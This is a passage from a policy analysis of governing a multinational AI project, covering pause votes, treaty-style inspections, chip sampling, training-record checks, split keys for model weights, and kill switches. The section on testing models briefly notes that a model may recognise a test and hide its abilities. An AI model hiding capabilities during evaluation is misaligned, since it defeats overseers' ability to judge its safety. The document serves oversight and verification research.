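Suppose the project is training a model in its Texas data centre, and a test shows that the model can take over a power grid's control systems. Staff raise the alarm within half an hour, the target OpenAI sets for itself. The news then has to reach nine governments. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. With a similar channel, all nine governments would know within an hour and a half.

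At hour 2, the Netherlands orders a pause. At hour 3, the United States objects, because it thinks the test is flawed and a rival is 90 days behind. The other seven founders side with the Netherlands. Each has a duty officer, so a reply takes 24 hours on average instead of five days.

| Time | Unanimity to stop | Six of nine founders to stop | Pause that lapses after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | Model runs | Model runs while members consult | Model stops |
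| Hour 3 | The American objection settles the matter | Model runs | Model remains stopped |
| Hour 14 | Model runs | Model runs; four founders have agreed | Four founders have agreed, which confirms the pause |
| Hour 28 | Model runs | Six founders have agreed; model stops | Model remains stopped |
| Hour 74 | Model runs | Model remains stopped | Model would have restarted if too few had agreed |

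The six-of-nine column assumes that only the number of founders counts. If stopping also requires two thirds of the votes, the United States can block it with its 52% of the votes, and the result is the same as under unanimity. The result also depends on whether members vote to stop or to continue. If continuing required unanimity, the Netherlands could keep the model off indefinitely.

Partners may be less sure than this. If each of the seven has only a 50% chance of supporting the Netherlands, there is a 23% chance that six founders agree to stop the run. Under the lapsing pause, the run stops for 72 hours regardless, and there is a 77% chance that enough founders confirm the pause. If the alarm is false and nobody confirms, the project loses three days of its 90-day lead. That delay seems reasonable because it allows time to repeat the test.

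### When the urgent act is a defence

Now suppose the danger comes from outside. Criminals are using a stolen model to attack hospitals in all nine countries, and the joint project has a model that can find and repair the flaws they exploit. The United States wants to deploy it immediately. One partner objects because it fears the repairs would give American intelligence a way into its systems. The timetable is the same as before.

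Under unanimity, the hospitals get no help. Under the six-of-nine rule, the United States needs five of the other seven partners, and the repairs begin at about hour 28. If the objecting partner can order a 72-hour pause on any of the project's activities, they begin at hour 74, even though every other founder wants them sooner. If the number of infected hospitals doubled every 12 hours, there would be about 5 times as many at hour 28 as at the start, and about 72 times as many at hour 74. (The rate is invented, but attacks that spread automatically do grow this way at first.)

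The power to pause should therefore not extend to defences that members have approved in advance. The treaty could allow these to be deployed provisionally. Like a pause, the deployment would start at once and end after 72 hours unless four founders confirmed it. This rule would favour the dominant member, which could call almost anything a defence. A model that finds flaws to repair can also find flaws for its owner to attack. Members could limit abuse by distributing the repairs without widening access to the model, sending them to all founders at the same time, and letting each hospital's operator decide whether to install them. The treaty could also require the project's technical head and a duty officer from one partner to approve the start. Both would need to be on call with authority to answer, or the second approval could cause delays like those the dual key caused in Bosnia.

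Both emergencies could also involve the same model. If the model in Texas were already defending the hospitals when it failed its test, pausing it would remove the danger but also stop its defensive work. The project could avoid this trade-off by keeping an older, well-tested model ready to take over the defence.

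## Inspections that the dominant member cannot block

A founder can order a pause only if it learns that something has gone wrong. If a model failed a safety test in the Texas data centre and the American staff did not report it, the other eight founders would need to send in inspectors to find out. Under the voting rules in MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States could keep the inspectors out, whether an inspection counted as enforcement, which it can block, or as day-to-day business, which it decides alone.

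The partners therefore need a separate rule for inspections. Arms control treaties contain several, and they differ mainly in what happens when governments disagree.

### Who can order an inspection and who can stop it

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another member's territory where it suspects a breach. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the procedure. The request goes to the director-general of the treaty's organisation, who starts preparing at once, and to its executive council, which has 12 hours to stop the inspection. The council can stop it only if three quarters of all council members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

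The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty makes it harder for the accuser to get an inspection. Under the text published by the treaty's organisation (CTBTO, 2023), at least 30 of the council's 51 members must vote for an inspection within 96 hours. Again, neither the accuser nor the accused has a vote. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the approval, then continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. The treaty has never taken effect, so nobody has used these rules in a real case.

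The chemical weapons council has 41 seats, and 31 members must object to stop an inspection. If the accuser and the accused both hold seats, the other 39 members can vote, and nine of them can ensure the inspection goes ahead by not objecting. On the test-ban council, 49 members could vote in the same situation, and 20 could block the inspection by withholding their support.

New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, required no vote to authorize an inspection. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The visiting team named the site within four hours of landing. Neither side had to allege a violation first, and both made heavy use of the right. A count dated October in *New START Treaty Inspection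 Activities Treaty Year Two* shows 14 American inspections and 12 Russian ones. But the quota could not compel a country to admit inspectors. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 before they had resumed.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can ask for a special inspection when its routine ones leave doubts. The agency normally needs the state's agreement, but its board can demand access if it considers the matter urgent. In the best-known case, which Scher and colleagues mention, intelligence about undeclared plutonium led the agency to call for a special inspection in North Korea. North Korea refused in 1993 and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

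### The veto in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the chemical weapons rule but reversed its default. In their draft agreement, an inspection goes ahead only if the United States and China, the first members of the Executive Council, both approve it. The draft makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so either country can veto an inspection of its own sites. Either could also veto an inspection of a friendly country. Other parties can request an inspection but have no vote on it.

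The veto does less harm at declared data centres, because the draft already puts inspectors there permanently. It matters more at undeclared sites, where a state would hide a secret project.

One fix would be to take away the suspect's vote, as the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties do. On a council of two, the accuser would then decide alone. The draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, so the result would resemble New START's quota. Each power would have to accept up to 20 surprise visits a year, possibly to military sites, and perhaps neither would sign. But without some such change, the two most important suspects can block challenge inspections.

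The draft contains a second, less obvious veto, because the inspected country must approve the members of the inspection team and could delay an inspection by rejecting one name after another. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which helps if countries approve the inspectors in advance and cannot easily withdraw that approval. Under New START, each side listed up to 300 inspectors, and the other could reject a name only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal indictment.

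Suppose a project has nine founders and the Netherlands suspects the United States of a violation. Under the chemical weapons rule, blocking an inspection would take three quarters of the nine, so all seven uninvolved founders would have to object. Under the test-ban rule, an inspection would need approval from about 59% of the council, or six of the nine.

| Rule | What the Netherlands would need |
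|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | One of the seven others declines to object |
| Test-ban treaty | Six of the seven others vote in favour |
| New START | An unused inspection in its yearly quota |
| IAEA special inspection | American agreement, or an order from the board |
| Scher and colleagues' draft, with the United States on the council | American agreement |

The chemical weapons rule and the quota are best suited to a project with a dominant member. Under the test-ban rule, the United States would need the support of only two other members to block an inspection, and four of its partners already share intelligence with it.

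### When nobody wants to accuse

A right to demand inspections does little if governments are afraid to use it. In the first 24 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member requested a challenge inspection, despite suspected violations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the Syrian civil war.

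Two papers from a research event at Uppsala University in April 2026 examine how earlier treaties organised their inspections. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) analyses 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 31 agreements. (The other paper counts 33 agreements in what appears to be the same data.) In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In treaties with more members, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, while a body created by the treaty carried out the inspections in 26% and an existing outside organisation in 21%. International bodies ran only 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. Mechanisms of this kind made up 43% of those run by international bodies, against 5% of those in which states inspected each other.

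Thirteen is a small sample, and the data show only which arrangements governments agreed to, which may never have detected a violation. Still, the pattern makes sense for a joint project. If each of nine founders inspected the other eight, there would be 72 inspector-host pairs, and New Zealand would struggle to staff its share. The other Uppsala paper, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, adds that a suspect would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

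Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the violator is backed by a great power. They propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the monitoring data would prompt an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. The case for such triggers is even stronger in a joint project, where the suspect may be the great power itself.

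They leave the design of the triggers to later work. In a joint project, a trigger might be a chip that is missing from a count, a camera that goes dark, or a site that uses far more electricity than its declared work requires. False alarms would limit how sensitive the triggers can be. With 200 monitored sites and a daily check that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 times, inspectors would make 73 needless visits a year (200 × 365 ÷ 1,000), nearly four times the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft. An error rate of one in 10,000 would reduce this to about seven, but a less sensitive check also misses more real breaches. The dominant member would know the thresholds and could try to stay under them. Inspectors should also make some visits at random, and changing the thresholds should require the approval of six founders.

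A dominant member can also weaken inspections by cutting the inspectors' budget. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes neither that budget nor the appointment of the chief inspector, so the United States could decide both alone. The treaty could keep the previous year's budget in force until six founders agree on a new one. Inspectors also need to be hired before a crisis. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send a team to investigate an alleged attack in less than 24 hours because it keeps staff and funds ready, according to the International Peace Institute (2017).

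Good inspectors would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Fifty engineers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, which is under 1% of $6.6 billion, one forecast of the cost of a leading training run in 2028. The salary scales of international organisations are therefore more likely to be the obstacle than the total cost.

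### What can work today

Inspectors would have a much easier job inside the joint project than at a member's other sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources. Shared institutions normally give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the pooled resources. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres may compute, but could after five years of serious effort. A joint project needs both kinds of agreement because MacAskill's limit on training runs also applies to the members' national and commercial data centres.

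These judgements rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread a training run over many small data centres at little cost, that methods improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) reach a similar view in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Most of the methods they survey still need years of research, but physical access can often replace the missing technology. The most recent paper on the subject, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by the Chinese and Western researchers Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), came out on 24 November 2026. It discusses how to turn a general goal into a specific claim that somebody can check, and sorts the ways of checking into oversight, proof and infrastructure. It describes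 the mechanisms as varying in maturity and calls for more research and testing.

### Counting chips and checking a sample

The simplest check is to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors do this at data centres and install cameras to make sure that no chips are removed. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work states that governments could start this almost immediately.

Inspectors counting chips need a register to check their count against. In Scher and colleagues' draft, each country has 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100s, listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip stays on the register until inspectors have overseen its destruction, because otherwise a country could declare working chips broken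 and use them elsewhere.

Chips that report their own location are still a future project. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server within one thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres away. But each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could have another device answer from the right place. Scher and Thiergart consider present chips too easy to tamper with, and designers are trying to fix this.

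Even without such chips, inspectors need to know whether anyone has altered the hardware or the monitoring equipment attached to it. They can't take apart 100,000 chips, so they have to sample. Suppose that somebody has tampered with a share f of the chips. One random check misses the tampering with probability 1 − f, and m independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − f)^m. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is therefore

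1 − (1 − f)^m.

If 1% of the chips are altered, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

| Share of chips altered | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Inspectors need about 299 checks whether a data centre holds 20,000 chips or a million.

New START relied on the same principle. Inspectors visiting a missile base could choose one missile and count its warheads, and the host country couldn't know which one they would pick. If a tenth of the missiles had carried too many warheads, ten such visits in a year would have had a 65% chance of exposing at least one.

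The formula assumes that a check never misses an altered chip. If checks miss half of them, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. The sample must also be random. Inspectors in a hurry might check five full racks of 72 chips, for a total of 360, which is more than 299. But if the host had altered every chip in 1% of the racks and none elsewhere, they would have only a 5% chance of picking an altered rack.

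The 1% example understates how well sampling would detect the kind of cheating that the partners fear most. The 100,000 H100s needed for a secret run of 10²⁷ FLOP are about 9% of the American total. If they were all on the register, 31 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A government that understood this would keep its secret chips off the register, and sampling from the register would not find them.

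### Accounting for the chips' time

A correct count of the chips doesn't show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check this. The data centre records what each chip did, inspectors test whether the records are true, and the operator then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

At half of its theoretical speed, an H100 performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 562 million chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s supplies 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors confirm that a little over 36% of those chip-hours went to other work, too few remain for the run.

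The United States as a whole has 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, which supply 9.5 billion chip-hours a year, and the same run would need only 6% of that computing time. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for 94% of all American AI computing. Exempting military and intelligence data centres could defeat the inspections if those sites held more than about 6% of the country's chips. Scher and colleagues allow lighter monitoring at such sites because they expect governments to insist on it, but they do not allow an exemption.

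Inspectors can test training records by repeating part of the training. They load a saved copy of the model, run the recorded code on the recorded data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The sampling formula applies to records too, so they only need to repeat a random sample of the segments between saved copies. If 1% of the segments are false, repeating 299 random segments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment.

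How long this test takes depends on the length of the segments. Suppose the inspectors have 1,000 H100s of their own. If the operator has divided a run of 10²⁷ FLOP into a million segments, repeating 299 of them takes a week. If it has saved only 10,000 copies of the model, each segment is 100 times as long, and the test takes nearly two years. However, saving a million copies of a very large model would require an enormous amount of storage. The founders should agree on how often to save before the run begins, because recreating missing copies afterwards would be expensive.

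Inside the joint project, where the partners' staff may see the code and data, inspectors could start repeating segments with existing equipment. At a member's private or military sites, the owner would have to send its records to a computer that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and nobody has built such a computer.

Other methods don't require inspectors to see the records. Training requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas answering users' questions mostly involves sending text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only physical access and small changes to existing equipment. They are less hopeful about inferring a chip's activity from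 its power consumption, because a government could disguise the pattern.

A limit on connections would suit a commercial data centre in Ohio that is supposed to run finished models, but it would be useless at the project's own data centre in Texas, which is meant for training. It also wouldn't reveal whether a member was using a new model to design the next one. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous research. If the founders required consent for using new models in AI research, inspectors at a member's own sites would currently have to enforce that rule mainly through logs, interviews and informants.

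### Testing the right model

Partners who want to test a model for dangerous abilities or lost safeguards must first make sure that the host gives them the model it uses and not a weaker one. A computer can reduce a model's weights to a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters a single number in them. If the fingerprints of the tested model and the model in use match, the two models are the same. The inspectors still need proof that the host took the second fingerprint from the model it is actually running.

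Scher and Thiergart suggest taking the model's fingerprint inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from everyone else. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this feature, but a well-equipped government might be able to break into it. In the joint project's own data centre, inspectors could avoid this problem by watching staff load the model and taking the fingerprint themselves.

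The tests are less reliable than the seals. According to MIRI's summary, as of 2026, AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. A model may also recognise a test and hide what it can do. A pass is therefore good evidence that the model is the one the members approved, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, officials of the technical body run the tests. Other governments may receive a summary of the results, but they get no access to a model that another country trained. A joint project shouldn't copy that rule, because the partners would own part of the model and a summary would leave them dependent on whoever wrote it.

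### Looking for a secret project

The hardest task is to find a data centre that isn't on the list. The 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. A satellite or a record of electricity sales might reveal a site of that size, but the United States has many large data centres, and a secret one would look like the others. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to show a country's activities in broad terms, such as its investment in chips and power, but not what the computers are doing.

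Spying on the United States would also be awkward for its partners, especially the four that rely on its satellites and intercepts. All ten clauses in the Uppsala data that forbid interfering with another party's satellites and similar equipment are in treaties between two countries, as are all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think such a clause would help in an AI treaty with many members, where it would be new.

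Following the chips from the factory is more promising. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. The supply chain for AI chips has few enough factories for similar monitoring. Scher and colleagues note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, that two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

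The dominant member can't block inspections that its partners carry out on their own territory. South Korea could report how much memory its manufacturers ship to American customers, and the Netherlands could report on machines for new American chip factories. If Taiwan cooperated, the partners could compare the number of processors sent to the United States with the number on the American register. This method wouldn't find chips that went missing before counting began, and it would become less effective as the United States built more of its own factories.

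The other source of information is people. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protection to be effective for almost any kind of agreement, and neither needs new technology. A secret project would need skilled staff, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could therefore notice if many of them changed jobs at once and stopped publishing. Their draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence whistleblowers and offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An American engineer on a classified project would still risk prison, and might doubt that the Netherlands or Canada would refuse an American extradition request.

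### The fear of leaks

Governments and companies object that inspectors would steal secrets, and the fear is reasonable. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own agreement. An inspector who can copy a model's weights poses the same risk as a thief, and a foreign intelligence service would want its own people on the inspection team.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's system of managed access, inspectors and the host negotiate what the inspectors may see. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or let the inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. If the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in another way. No citizen of the accusing or the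 accused country may be on the inspection team.

Some of this would work in a data centre. Inspectors can read serial numbers, trace cables and measure electricity without seeing any code, and the host can cover the screens. Scher and colleagues would also forbid inspectors to take storage devices out of a training facility. But while logging off the computers at a chemical plant protects business secrets without hiding any chemicals, doing so in a data centre would hide what AI inspectors had come to check.

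The proposed answer is a data centre that all sides trust, with hardware and software that members have examined together. The host would submit its secret records, and the data centre would run a program that every member had approved and release only an agreed result, such as confirmation that a training record was genuine. Harack and colleagues combine this with simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres, and think the scheme could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. It would depend heavily on whether members could rule out a hidden flaw in the hardware. The United States designs most AI chips, so its partners might suspect that it knew of weaknesses they didn't.

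Secrecy is a weaker objection inside the joint project than outside it, because the partners are entitled to know what they are building. The objection is strongest at American military sites. The founders could send only British, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand inspectors there, who may already have the necessary clearance. The chip countries (Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands) would then have to rely on reports from America's closest allies. A team with at least one inspector from the chip countries would be harder for Washington to accept but far more convincing to them.

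### How long a result takes

The host can also use negotiations over access to gain time. Under the chemical weapons rules, it must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and it may then take up to 108 hours after the landing to let the inspectors in, which makes five days in total. The delay does limited harm at a chemical site, because the host must start recording vehicles leaving the site no later than 12 hours after the team lands, and the inspectors take over the recording when they reach the site.

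Watching the gates of a data centre wouldn't protect the evidence inside, because data can leave over the network and an operator can delete records. A one-terabyte file, large enough to hold the weights of many models, can leave through a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 14 minutes, and deletion is even faster. The monitoring equipment therefore has to be in place before anyone suspects a violation, and it should send fingerprints of the records to the other members every day so that they can detect later changes.

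With that preparation, a challenge inspection of the joint project could go as follows. The 1,000 H100s and ten minutes per chip are assumptions. The 24 hours for access and 48 hours for comments come from the MIRI draft and the test-ban treaty.

| Step | Time for the step | Time since the request |
|---|---|---|
| Other founders may object | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Host gives access to the site | 24 hours | 36 hours |
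| Five teams check 299 chips | 10 hours | 46 hours |
| Inspectors repeat 299 training segments | 7 days | 9 days |
| Host comments on the draft report | 2 days | 11 days |

If the research efficiency of the best models keeps doubling every three months, it would rise by about 9% during those 11 days. The test-ban treaty allows inspectors up to 130 days on site. In that time, efficiency would grow to 2.7 times its starting level, and the inspectors' report would describe a model that the host had already replaced.

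Eleven days is still longer than either of the emergency pauses considered earlier, which lapse after 72 hours or seven days. A dominant member that wanted a run to continue could admit the inspectors, cooperate, and wait for the pause to expire before they finished. The founders could prevent this by requiring a first report on the chips within 48 hours, and by letting any four founders extend the pause until inspectors have checked the training records. If the host refuses to let the inspectors in, the pause should continue until it admits them, whatever other penalties the members have agreed on.

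## Dividing the keys to model weights and data centres

If the United States ignored a pause and kept the inspectors out, the other eight founders could do nothing to the computers in Texas. Split keys and kill switches are supposed to change that by making some actions depend on information or signals that several governments control.

### Sharing a secret

Suppose eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet, but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir solved this problem with arithmetic.

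The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. Someone picks another number at random, say 3, and draws the line y = 5 + 3x, which has a height of 5 at x = 0. Britain learns that the height at x = 1 is 8, Japan learns that the height at x = 2 is 11, and Germany learns that the height at x = 3 is 14. Britain and Japan can together work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its height at x = 0 is 8 − 3 = 5. Britain alone cannot work out the secret, because lines through its single point can have any height at x = 0.

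With ordinary numbers, Britain would know that the secret is below 8 if it knew that the line slopes upwards. Shamir therefore uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. On a clock numbered from 0 to 10, 11 becomes 0 and 14 becomes 3, so the three pieces are 8, 0 and 3. For every possible secret, exactly one slope now gives Britain an 8. A secret of 5 needs a slope of 3, and a secret of 9 needs a slope of 10, because 19 wraps around to 8. Since the slope was random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely.

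Curves extend the method to more countries. Three points fix a parabola, and six points fix a curve of the form

y = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵.

In a k-of-n key scheme with k = 6 and n = 9, each of nine founders holds one point. Any six of them can combine their points to find the secret, but a group of five learns nothing about it.

The founders would divide an encryption key rather than the weights. In Shamir's scheme, each piece is as long as the secret, so dividing a one-terabyte file into nine pieces would produce nine terabytes of data. It is easier to encrypt the file with a 32-byte key and divide the key. Every founder can then keep a full copy of the encrypted file, which is useless without the key.

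Whoever creates the key could keep a copy. The cryptographer Victor Shoup (2025) described a simple method that lets a committee of up to about 13 members generate a key jointly, so that nobody ever holds all of it. The committee can also use the method to issue new pieces of the same key. As Shamir pointed out, old and new pieces don't combine, so if the founders replace their pieces every year and destroy the old ones, a spy who steals one piece a year will never have six that work together.

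### Weights in use

A split key protects model weights only while they are stored. Chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so if six founders approve a deployment in Texas, the machines there will hold readable weights for as long as the model runs. The host controls those machines and needs to copy the weights only once. Training is even harder to protect, because the weights are created unencrypted on the host's chips.

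This is a serious problem for MacAskill's plan because the takeover he fears would come just after the project produced AGI, when the weights would probably be in use.

One possible remedy is hardware that hides the weights from its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that encrypts whatever leaves it. The founders could then release the key only to particular chips, not to staff, and weights could leave a device only in a form that other approved devices can read. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe its secrets.

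When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, the protected chips on sale could not yet secure work spread across several AI chips, which any frontier model requires. Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their design is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. The United States would also hold the chips for years, giving it ample time to look for ways around their protections.

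The other remedy is to run the model without giving any one state all the weights. Two cryptographic techniques can already do calculations on hidden data. Homomorphic encryption works on encrypted numbers, and secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate jointly on pieces that none of them can read. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) ruled out both for training large neural networks because they need too much computing and communication. It proposed cutting the model into parts and giving each party one. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) still considered the cryptographic techniques too demanding to use at scale, and developed the splitting approach further.

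Long and colleagues' design splits a model's layers into a chain of stages, and each participant runs one. A dishonest participant could leave, rejoin at another stage and gradually collect the whole chain. To prevent this, neighbouring stages regularly apply a random mathematical transformation on one side of their boundary and its inverse on the other. The two cancel out, so the model's output stays the same, but stages copied at different times don't fit together. Doing this every 30 seconds made a running model about 3% slower and used 10% more memory. Someone who had copied every stage at different times would still have needed about 60% of the compute required to train the model from scratch.

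These results come from simulations on a single machine, using models of about a billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. They also assume that an attacker controls only a small part of the computing power, whereas the United States would host half of it in MacAskill's plan. The founders could avoid this problem by fixing the division, with the first half of the layers always in Texas and the second half always in the Netherlands. But a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token would have to cross the Atlantic and back before the next could start. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip over the distance of about 8,000 kilometres takes at least 80 milliseconds. This limits each conversation to about 12 tokens a second, which would be tolerable for a person but would badly slow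 an AI agent working through a long task.

Having to use 60% of the original training compute to restore a stolen model may not deter a superpower either. If that figure held for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which nobody has tested, 100,000 H100s at half speed would need about 140 days to restore the model, compared with 234 days to train a new one.

Splitting a model this way also makes it harder to inspect. The transformations change the weights every 30 seconds, so inspectors could no longer compare the running model's fingerprint with that of the model they tested. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design hinders safety evaluations.

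Neither remedy is ready to protect a frontier model from the state that owns the building. For now, partners would have to rely on inspectors who watch the network connections and check what people carry out. The split key is still useful for a model that the project has finished but not yet deployed, if inspectors saw the staff encrypt it and erase the readable copies.

### Keys that don't match the votes

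MacAskill would let any six of the nine founders unlock the weights, so six partners could do it without the United States. Releasing or deploying a model is a major decision, which the United States can block with its 52% of the votes. But the partners could lose that vote, unlock the weights anyway, and run the model on the half of the project's chips that they host.

The mismatch also works in the other direction. The draft treaty doesn't require a minimum number of founders to approve a decision, so the United States could win a vote to deploy a model with the help of non-founding investors. Four founders could then block the deployment by refusing to use their keys, even if the treaty obliged them to carry out a valid vote.

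If the keys are divided differently from the votes, control of the keys determines what happens, and the members will argue about whether it was legal. The founders should therefore settle the voting rule first and then divide the keys to match it. Shamir shows how to do this by giving some holders more than one piece of a key. In his example, a company's president has three pieces, each vice-president two and each executive one, and any three pieces are enough to sign a cheque.

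For the joint project, suppose each partner gets one piece and the United States plus any five partners should always be able to unlock the weights. The number of American pieces then determines what the partners can do alone. The last column assumes a 0.9 probability that each government can be reached in time.

| American pieces | Pieces needed | Partners who can unlock without the US | Chance that enough holders are available |
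|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 9 | 6 | 99% |
| 2 | 7 of 10 | 7 | 98% |
| 3 | 8 of 11 | All 8 | 94% |
| 4 | 9 of 12 | Never | 90% |

The first row is MacAskill's scheme, and the last matches his voting rule. If the United States holds four pieces, it needs five partners to reach nine. The eight partners together are always one piece short.

The United States would presumably insist on the last row, because it would be paying for more than half of the project and the first row would let six smaller countries take the result. But the last row would also leave the partners locked out if the United States seized the data centres. The third row is a reasonable compromise, because all eight partners would be very unlikely to act together unless the United States had done something outrageous. If the founders choose it, they should write the same exception into the voting rules.

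A rule based on vote shares is harder to reproduce with keys. The founders could encrypt the weights twice, once with a key that takes six of the nine founders to reconstruct and once with a key that takes 67 of 100 pieces, handed out in proportion to votes. They would have to issue new pieces each time somebody bought shares.

### When a key holder doesn't answer

Each additional key that a decision requires makes it more likely that somebody's absence will hold it up. If each of nine holders is available with probability p, the chance that at least k of them are available is

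P = Σ C(9, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 9,

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from nine. With p = 0.9, six of nine succeed 99% of the time. Seven of nine succeed 95% of the time and eight of nine 77%. If all nine must take part, they succeed only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), although each of them is usually available.

Making one holder indispensable has a similar drawback. In the last row of the table, the United States is unavailable 10% of the time, and the partners can't substitute for it. A second American official with a copy of the same pieces, available independently of the first, would raise the chance of success from 90% to about 98%.

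The formula assumes that absences are unrelated. A cyberattack or a cut cable could make several governments unreachable at once, so the real chance of failure is probably higher than the 1% calculated for six of nine.

A holder can also lose a key for good. The International Association for Cryptologic Research divided the key to its 2025 leadership election among three trustees and required all three pieces to count the votes. One trustee lost a piece, so nobody could count them. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that the association decided to repeat the election with a key that needs only two of the three trustees. The new rule allows for one lost piece, but it also makes it possible for two trustees to collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

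Suppose each of nine governments has a 1% chance of losing its piece in a given year. If the key needs all nine pieces, the founders have about a 9% chance of losing access to the weights that year. If it needs six, they lose access only if four governments lose their pieces before anyone replaces them, and the chance of that is roughly one in a million.

### Kill switches

A key holder who doesn't respond prevents an act, whereas a kill switch holder who responds wrongly causes a shutdown. MacAskill would give every founder access to the switches but doesn't specify how many of them must act together.

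If each founder can use the switch alone, the whole project depends on the least careful of the nine. Say each has a 2% chance per year of using it wrongly, because of a false alarm, a stolen password or a threat that goes too far. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%,

and over five years it is about 60%. Requiring two or three founders reduces this sharply, but it also makes the switch less likely to work when it is needed. If the United States is the one taking over, only the other eight can be expected to act, and some of them will be too frightened or too dependent on American protection.

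| Founders needed | Wrongful shutdown in a year | Switch works if each partner has a 50% chance of acting | Switch works if each has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 86% | 45% |

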